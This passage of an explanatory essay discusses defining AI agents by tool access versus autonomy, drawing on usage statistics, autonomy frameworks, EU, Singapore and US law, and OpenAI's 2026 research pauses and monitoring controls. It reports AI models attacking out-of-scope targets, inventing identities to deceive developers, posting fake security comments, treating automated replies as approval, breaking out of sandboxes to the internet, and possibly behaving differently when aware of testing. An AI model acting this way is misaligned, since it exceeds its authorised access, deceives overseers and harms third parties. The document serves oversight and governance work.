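Anthropic chose this definition partly because it could be applied to real traffic. The company can see which tools a customer's system calls, but it can't reliably link separate requests into one session, and can't see whether a person checks the result afterwards. An outside inspector would find it even harder to tell how independently an agent works, but an operator can give the inspector a list of the agent's tools, credentials and network rules before deployment.

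Measuring autonomy takes more work than checking which tools an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, proposes an "assisted evaluation" in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a threshold, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines its autonomy level. This can take five rounds. It also mixes autonomy with skill, because an unsupervised agent that does its job badly would fail the first round and be rated less autonomous than it is.

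Defining agents by their tools also avoids an old dispute about minds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a philosophical view on which being an agent means acting on beliefs and desires, as when someone reaches for a cup because they want coffee. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has either. An inspector who finds a payment tool doesn't need to settle this, because the tool can move money whether or not the model has beliefs or desires.

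According to Stein, the model determines whether an agent tends to misbehave, and the agent's tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. A model limited to analysing data might deceive its user, but it can't delete a database itself. Removing the tool that deletes databases prevents the deletion whether it would have resulted from a bad goal, an honest mistake or a hidden instruction, as long as the system has no other route to the database.

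### Five roles for the user

Stein's study relies on counting tools, but he says that tools don't determine an agent's autonomy, which depends on how the system is configured. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa wait for the user at most steps, while Claude Code can complete many steps from a single prompt.

Feng and colleagues describe an agent with a single model and set of tools to show that autonomy can vary while everything else stays fixed. The agent can operate a computer's windows and menus, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

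| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans the research and directs every step |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan, does some tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks for advice | Comments on the work but can't edit it directly |
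| 4. Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | Supplies passwords and approves or rejects |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report | Reads a log and can only switch the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who makes the choices. A level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, whereas a level 4 agent picks a short bulleted document and asks the user to confirm.

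A tool-based scheme would put this agent in the same tier at all five levels, since it controls a computer in each case. Yet at level 1 the user does most of the thinking, and at level 5 the user can't correct a mistake without stopping the work. Feng and colleagues also give the opposite case, an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It could process thousands of sums in the background without supervision, so it would have high autonomy but almost no power to affect anything.

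Their framework counts another AI agent as a possible user. Two agents that constantly consulted each other could therefore both be rated as having low autonomy even though no person was involved. To assess human oversight, an assessor would have to check whether the user is a person, as well as which role the user has.

Autonomy still depends partly on tools. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. If a developer adds a tool that can change a database, the agent has to make new decisions about when to ask the user, so its old rating may no longer be accurate.

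### A search system and a payment assistant

Suppose the Paris traveller uses two systems. One spends a month reading train fares and hotel reviews, deciding for itself what to look up next, and then delivers a summary. The other can buy tickets and book rooms, but it asks the traveller before every step, including each search. The two systems are in opposite corners of the table below.

| | User approves every step | No user involvement |
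|---|---|---|
| **Read-only search** | Looks up one train when asked | Researches fares and hotels for a month |
| **Payments** | Asks before each search, choice and purchase | Rebooks the trip whenever it finds a better fare |

The payment assistant ranks above the search system by tool access but below it by autonomy. The search system is close to level 5, while the payment assistant is close to level 1, where an agent may suggest actions but carries them out only after the user agrees. If the assistant asked for approval only before spending money, it would be at about level 4 with the same tools.

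Both rankings are useful. The payment assistant could cost the traveller more if its approval step failed, while the search system could go wrong for longer before anyone noticed. For example, if the search system misread the travel dates on the first day, it might spend the whole month comparing fares for the wrong weekend.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, place systems on two axes, one for autonomy and one for what a system can perceive and affect. They call a design like the payment assistant a "Supertool" and one like the month-long search an "Autonomous Monitor", and consider both workable in regulated settings. In public administration, for example, a Supertool might update a government record each time an official manually triggers it, and an Autonomous Monitor might continuously scan new legislation and post briefings to an internal dashboard.

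Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. Approval makes a bad purchase less likely, but if the traveller approves a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, the money is just as hard to recover as if the assistant had bought it alone.

They also argue that designers can't set the two axes independently. When a person checks the work less often, fewer errors get corrected, so a designer who raises a system's autonomy should reduce what it can change. They present this as design advice with a sketched diagram and don't measure how strong the relationship is. If most designers followed the advice, systems with the strongest tools would tend to have the least autonomy, and anyone who inferred autonomy from tools would tend to rank the systems in reverse order.

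### Autonomy in a million tool calls

Anthropic's study provides some evidence on how the two are related in practice. Its researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores for each cluster.

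| Cluster of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding disguised backdoors that steal API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes on live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring the health of computer systems | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Most clusters had low risk scores, while their autonomy scores varied widely. Few combined high risk with high autonomy. Designers may be limiting autonomy where the stakes are high, as Safin and Balta advise, but the same pattern would also appear if risky uses were simply rare.

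The risk scores also don't follow the order of the tool tiers. Displaying medical records requires only read access, yet it scored twice as high as trading cryptocurrency. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades went through, so some may have been simulated. It also believes many of the riskiest clusters, including much of the apparent data theft, were safety evaluations. Claude gave these scores without fixed criteria for each score, so they are better for comparing clusters than for deciding how dangerous any one of them is.

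About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% appeared to have some form of human involvement. The 73% is probably too high, because the researchers' check of Claude's labels found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, but was nearly always right when it labeled them as having none. At least about 270,000 calls in the sample therefore seem to have had no human involved. The 73% is a better upper limit on direct human oversight than the 80% given in a footnote, because the 80% also includes safeguards that don't require a person.

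Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. This is the share of calls, not the share of agents that take irreversible actions. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, an agent that made 250 calls during a job would make two of them, but they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. The sample also gives extra weight to programming, where agents make many small edits in a row.

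The low figure suggests that an operator could require approval for irreversible actions without interrupting the user often. However, Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. A fixed rule requiring approval for every outgoing email would be more dependable than asking the model to judge each one.

People were less involved in more complex work. They appeared to take part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

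Autonomy also changes as users gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many of them seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for problems.

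Claude Code's longest turns, or periods of uninterrupted work, also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while a typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. All these figures predate Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to make auto mode the default for most new sessions, so people probably approve a smaller share of actions by hand now.

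These changes weaken tool access as a definition of autonomy, but they give a practical reason to base rules on it. A user can go from approving every action to approving none by changing one setting, or may do so gradually without ever deciding to. An operator usually has to add a new account or payment tool on purpose, which gives someone a chance to review the change.

### The same tools with different models

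An agent's risk depends on its model as well as its tool access. In September 2026, AISI tested whether OpenAI's models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI ran the tests entirely in simulation, with the models' cyber classifiers switched off.

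Astra's rate was about 4.6 times Sol's. AISI's one-sentence summary confirms only that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither the summary nor Help Net Security's report states whether the models had the same tools, computing budget and number of attempts. The comparison is therefore only suggestive evidence that models with the same tools can pose different risks, and the exact ratio deserves little weight.

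The percentages also count only completed attacks, so they reflect skill as well as willingness. Sol may have attempted some attacks that it lacked the skill to finish. But AISI found that Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions more often than the older models, including inventing identities to deceive developers and posting fake comments against accurate security reviews. A difference in skill alone seems unlikely to explain that.

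A separate AISI test provides clearer evidence about skill. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, where a model must gain administrative control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while Sol never succeeded.

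AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attacks, and a configuration error gave the Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could defeat a well-defended company. It does show that a system's action space depends partly on the model. In the notation of the collapse argument, the same set of tools P can lead to a larger set of effects C(P) when a more capable model uses them. An operator should therefore estimate C(P) from what a very skilled user could do with the tools, because a new model may be able to do things that earlier models could not.

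The supply-chain simulation also shows a weakness in ranking agents by autonomy. On Feng's scale, stopping for approval at a consequential step is a sign of lower autonomy, but asking reduces risk only if someone reads the request and can refuse it. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, while Astra, which asked most, also attacked most.

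OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls. OpenAI's system card for Astra also rates it as better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI has a commercial reason to present its newer model as safer, but its results needn't conflict with AISI's. AISI tested hacking tasks without the usual classifiers, whereas OpenAI's tests covered more ordinary work, and a model may be safer than its predecessor in ordinary work but more dangerous in hacking tasks.

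AISI says the main limitation of its simulation is that the models may have noticed they were in one and behaved differently. It still thinks Astra could attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

### Strong reasoning without agency

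If capable models are most dangerous when they act, one response is to build systems that reason well but don't act. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed one, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and very limited means of acting.

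The system would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect the uncertainty. A traveller could ask how likely a train is to be late and get an estimate of 15%, but the system wouldn't try to get the traveller to their destination.

In this proposal, removing the tools isn't enough. A model with a goal but no tools could still choose its answers to influence whoever reads them, for example by exaggerating the chance of a delay so that the traveller picks another train. Scientist AI is supposed to answer according to what is probably true, regardless of what people will do with the answer. Developers have to achieve this through the model's design and training, and nobody can tell from a list of its tools whether they have.

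Other frameworks also treat the means of acting as only one part of agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel name four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A system's tools largely determine its efficacy and contribute to its generality, but they don't indicate much about how complex its goals are. Lassiter and Bent list tool use as one of six components of environmental interaction, which is one of their five dimensions.

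A developer could undo the separation by building a scaffold around a Scientist AI. The scaffold could query the model to find which of 50 possible actions was most likely to produce the cheapest trip, carry out that action, report the result to the model and repeat. The model would still only answer questions, but the whole system would pursue a goal and act on the world. So withholding agency requires controlling both the model and how other software uses its answers.

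Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. This keeps some of the benefits of agents, but it depends on accurate estimates for situations that may never have occurred. The 2025 paper is a research proposal, so it doesn't settle whether such a system would match the reasoning of the best models or how much useful work people would give up by choosing it.

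### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

Access to powerful tools isn't enough to make a system an autonomous agent. A payment assistant that asks before every step can spend money but decides almost nothing alone. Adding "and works without supervision" to the definition would exclude that assistant but still include a bank's standing order. The order pays the rent every month without anyone's approval, but it only repeats a fixed instruction. Shavit and colleagues' definition requires that nobody has specified an agentic system's behaviour in advance, which rules out the standing order.

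Action tools aren't necessary for autonomy either. The month-long search system can only read, but it chooses its own steps and pursues a goal for weeks. Even a system with no tools might qualify. A sales chatbot could spend an hour persuading a customer to sign a contract, choosing its own arguments without supervision from the company. It would affect the world only through what the customer reads and decides.

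An agent needs some way for its output to affect something outside it. But this requirement is too weak to distinguish agents from other software, because any chatbot meets it when someone reads its output.

Tool access is therefore evidence of what a system could do, and its absence is much stronger evidence than its presence. If the Paris system has no payment tool, no stored card and no way to reach anyone who would pay on its behalf, the traveller can be fairly confident that it won't spend their money, whichever model it runs on. If it has a payment tool, the traveller still needs to know who approves each purchase and what the model does when nobody answers a request for approval.

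## Tool access as a dividing line in company rules and law

Several times in 2026, OpenAI used tool access to decide which of its own research could continue after security failures. Lawmakers have relied on tool access much less when deciding which systems their rules for AI agents cover.

### OpenAI's rules from July to November

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use a tool that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

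In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks and uses the scores to adjust its later behaviour. OpenAI's earlier rules had not covered all training and inference (running a model to produce output) with tools. On 7 August, after deciding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to all inference with Astra that involved tools.

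On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the public internet when it should have had only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's news agency report *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The date of the incident comes from OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* gives 2 September, probably a typo for 20.

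OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training score had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, and OpenAI published the new terms on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The terms bar live internet access during frontier training but let the agents use their tools on stored pages. Engadget reports that the ban will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI has not explained what those safeguards would be. The ban was still in force on 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

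| Date in 2026 | Work covered | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models that could run code or use internet-capable tools in research clusters | Pause |
| August | Training and evaluations with tools, for models at Sol's level or above; all Astra inference with tools | Monitor |
| September | Training, evaluation and inference "with tool-use (defined broadly)", for the most capable models | Pause |
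| 1 October | Frontier training | Resume without live internet |
| 18 November | All internal deployments that use tools | Monitor |

### A fast rule and a lasting one

A broad tool-use rule is quick to apply. To decide whether the September pause covered a job, OpenAI's staff mainly had to know which model it used and whether the model had tools. They didn't have to work out what each tool could affect or whether each sandbox was sound, which could have taken weeks.

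But a broad rule also stops a lot of harmless work. OpenAI trains these models to act as agents, so a ban on tools halts much of their training, even a job whose only tool is a calculator. A company can tolerate that more easily for 11 days than for a year. The October rule let the agents use their tools again but restricted what the tools could reach. This fits the earlier finding that a general-purpose tool's tier depends on what it can reach.

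The case is only modest evidence that a network rule is better than a tool-use rule. OpenAI never presented the September pause as permanent, so lifting it doesn't prove that the tool-use rule had failed. The company also strengthened its isolation and monitoring when it banned internet access, so nobody can tell how much the ban contributed. And it was applying the rule to its own staff, who had less reason to look for loopholes than a customer or competitor would.

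OpenAI did keep tool use as the trigger for monitoring. This makes sense because a rule can be too broad without doing much harm if its consequences are mild. Monitoring a harmless calculator job uses some computing power, while pausing it stops the whole job.

The network rule applies only to training and most evaluation, while OpenAI's employees can give models in internal use access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack and code repositories, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. During internal use, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. The rule also doesn't cover customers' use of released models.

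At first, "no internet access" still allowed some connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after July, OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents then found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions. It says the agents found no route that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect.

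Anthropic drew a similar line when it temporarily removed live internet access from all its internal model evaluations, according to the Malayalam-language news outlet Madhyamam.

### Wording that two readers can apply alike

In OpenAI's September sentence, "with tool-use" may apply to inference alone or to training and evaluation as well. IANS took the sentence to mean that all training and evaluation had stopped. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a pause on "certain" training, evaluation and inference that involved tools. An OpenAI researcher could resolve the ambiguity by asking a colleague, but the same ambiguity in a public rule would probably lead to litigation.

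The company has since used another phrase, "agentic inference". In November, it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research workload that involves agentic inference must now be linked to an approved safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. A model that calls a calculator once is using a tool, but people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as agentic.

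A rule can also apply regardless of tool access. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would cover runs without tools, which makes sense if the concern includes what the model learns as well as what it can reach during training. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

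### Tools in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of users. One criterion, on the model's capabilities, includes its level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to".

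Tools are therefore one consideration among many. Annex XIII doesn't rank them or say how many would be enough, and it lists autonomy separately. Connecting a model to a bank wouldn't automatically give it systemic-risk status, and a model that already had that status would keep it even if its provider removed every tool.

The criterion is also hard to apply because the Act classifies models, and the same model can have different tools in different products. The Commission could count the tools that the model's provider supplies, the tools that customers commonly add, or everything the model could use if someone connected it. Annex XIII doesn't specify which tools count. Counting common additions would be the most realistic choice, but the Commission would then need evidence about how customers use the model, such as Stein's download figures.

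The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists access to tools and the level of human oversight as separate sources of systemic risk. The chapter also calls for companies to evaluate a model with scaffolds and tools like those it will have in use, since a company could otherwise test a model as a plain chatbot and then sell it as an agent.

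OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Unlike the company's older Preparedness Framework, it depends on legal thresholds for training compute. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety report on a model if new integrations with other software increase the risk. Whether the rules cover a model therefore depends largely on its training compute, but a company may have to reassess a covered model after connecting it to a new tool.

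### Singapore's two questions

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which reached version 1.5 in May 2026, separates an agent's action space from its autonomy. The action space depends on the tools and systems the agent may use, while autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and how much people are involved in its work. Organisations that follow the framework have to consider both.

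In the earlier comparison of two travel systems, the payment assistant had a large action space and little autonomy, and the month-long search system had the reverse. A rule based on a single scale would have to rank one as riskier overall. Under Singapore's approach, the traveller could require a spending cap for the payment assistant and a weekly check on the search system's progress.

The framework is guidance, so it doesn't have to define its categories exactly. A regulator fining companies under the same scheme would need much firmer boundaries. Experts disagree over which tools are general-purpose, which suggests those boundaries would be hard to write.

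### No statutory definition by tools

No statute in force appears to define an AI agent by its tools. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy and infers how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A chatbot without tools meets this definition because its answers can influence people.

California's Act defines a frontier model by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk refers to what a model does, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition applies whether the model uses a browser, a code interpreter or another tool.

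The closest legal concept is the "electronic agent" in the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, which made electronic contracts valid. The Act defines it as a program used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing the action at the time. A standing order that pays the month's rent would probably qualify, but a travel assistant that asks before every purchase probably would not. Because the definition depends on the absence of human review, it defines agents by their autonomy.

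Lawmakers have good reasons to avoid a list of tools. Products change faster than statutes, as the rapid growth in public MCP tools suggests, and compute is easier to measure before a company releases a model. But compute is a poor guide to how a model is used in a particular case, since a highly capable model can be confined to an isolated spreadsheet while a weaker one has the password to a live database. A rule about deployment therefore still needs some way to describe access.

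### What an inspector could check

Four kinds of records would tell an inspector most of what a system can reach.

| Record | What it can establish | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Which functions the model can request | What a browser or code interpreter can reach |
| Network rules | Which machines the system may contact | Errors in the set-up and flaws in permitted services |
| Credentials | Which accounts the system can use, and for what | Keys in files that the agent can read |
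| Logs | What the system has done | Actions that the logging didn't capture |

The inspector should compare these records with the running system. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that its models had reached the public internet during an evaluation. According to the models' instructions, they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. An inspector who read only the instructions would have approved the evaluation. As in Anthropic's similar case, a quick check of the network connection would probably have revealed the mistake.

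The inspector should also check each key's permissions with the service that issued it, since the user's description may be wrong. PocketOS created its token to manage web domains, but the same token could delete the company's live database.

Logs show what the system has done and whether anyone can stop it. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff confused about whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. An inspector who checked only for monitoring software and a trained reviewer would have missed this failure.

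Control Room addresses this failure. Each research job has an identity number, and before producing more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. After an instruction to stop a job, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. This limit doesn't include the time people take to decide, so an inspector should run a drill and time the whole process from the first alert.

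Simple checks like these find configuration errors, but not flaws that only a very skilled attacker could exploit. OpenAI used its most cyber-capable models and a lot of computing power to search for such flaws. Few regulators could do the same, but they could require the company to run the search and let outside experts examine the results. The certificate should then name the model used for the testing.

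### When a customer adds a tool

Suppose a company sells the Paris system with read-only search and a sealed code interpreter, and an inspector certifies it. The next day, a customer connects an email account, which lets the system write to strangers. The certificate no longer describes the system accurately, even though the model and the original tools are unchanged.

A company can't test every combination in advance. If it offers 20 optional connections, each of which may be on or off, its customers can create

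2²⁰ = 1,048,576

different set-ups. A more practical method is to check each connection for the three properties in Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta". That takes 20 × 3 = 60 judgements. Software can then combine the properties of whatever the customer has switched on and require approval when all three are present.

In this example, search already exposes the system to untrusted content. Connecting the email account would immediately trigger a review because it adds the other two properties, private data and a way to send it out. The method would miss other kinds of danger, such as the power to delete a database, so the company would also have to check for irreversible changes. It must also consider credentials in its 60 judgements, since the same connection may let one customer read a calendar and another edit it.

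The provider of a hosted model can help enforce such a rule. The scaffold sends the model a list of tools, so the provider can see when an email function first appears. But the provider sees only the name and description that the customer wrote. A customer could name a function "save note" and have it send an email. The provider also can't see what the customer's software does with the request, or whether someone approves it first. Final responsibility has to rest with whoever connects the tool, because only they can see the whole system.

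### Models that anyone can download

A provider can't enforce a rule on copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The provider receives no tool lists or logs from those copies and can't stop them. Control Room works because every research job has to get the model's next output from OpenAI's own software. A person running a downloaded model also runs the software that produces its output, and can remove the check.

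The developer of an open-weight model could publish it without any tools and truthfully say that it cannot affect anything outside itself. An hour later, a user could connect it to a browser and a bank account. Annex XIII's phrase about tools is least helpful for open-weight models, because they can be released with no tools and later given almost any.

Even an open-weight model gets its access to tools from someone. An email company decides who may send mail, a bank decides whether to release a payment, and a cloud company rents out the machine. A wallet with a 300-euro payment limit blocks larger payments whichever model requests them. Rules for operators and for these services would therefore cover open-weight models better than rules for model developers would. They would do less to stop someone who runs a model at home and intends harm, since that person won't apply for approval and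 may use stolen accounts.

### Two clauses and one code interpreter

A rule can list tools by name or describe the access a system has. Suppose a company wants a safety officer to approve risky systems before anyone switches them on, and its first draft of the rule lists tools by name.

> **Clause A.** An operator must obtain approval before running an AI system that has an email tool, a browser, a computer-control tool or a payment tool.

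The second version covers network access and credentials.

> **Clause B.** An operator must obtain approval before running an AI system whose tools let it (a) send data to anyone except its user and the companies that run it, or (b) use a credential to change a record, send a message or spend money outside its sandbox. The operator must test the running system for both abilities, and test it again after any change to its tools, network rules, credentials or model.

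The table applies both clauses to the four earlier set-ups of a code interpreter, assuming that the system has no other tools.

| Set-up | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | No approval | No approval |
| Approved list of sites | No approval | Approval |
| Open internet | No approval | Approval |
| Open internet with credentials | No approval | Approval |

Clause A has the same result for all four systems, although the first can only return a spreadsheet and the last can spend the user's money. Adding "code interpreter" to the list would make all four need approval, including the sealed one. A rule based on the tool's name can't distinguish them, because the name is the same in each. An operator could also avoid Clause A by offering email as a function inside a code library, so that the tool list shows only "run code".

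Clause B separates the sealed interpreter from the others, but it is too broad. A program that can contact only a railway's timetable site needs approval, just like one that can post on any forum. The company could exempt requests for web addresses that a crawler has already recorded, as in OpenAI's link check, and requests to sites where visitors can't post or upload anything. Each exemption would make the rule less burdensome but give the inspector more to verify.

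Clause B also doesn't cover some kinds of harm. An agent with no network access or credentials could still delete the user's only copy of the family photographs if it could write to the disk where they were stored. A third condition, covering any data that the operator can't restore alone, would close this gap. Clause B also doesn't cover a chatbot that talks its user into a bad contract, and no rule about tools or networks is likely to.

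The most important word in Clause B is "can", because it extends the approval requirement to systems that are able to send data out without permission. OpenAI had not meant to give the July and September research environments open internet access, so a rule based on permission would have exempted both, while Clause B would have required approval for them. The drawback is that an operator may break the rule unknowingly because of an undiscovered flaw. A fair penalty would depend on how the operator tested the system. An operator who never tested the network connection should face a heavier penalty than one who had a capable model search for a way out and missed an unknown flaw.
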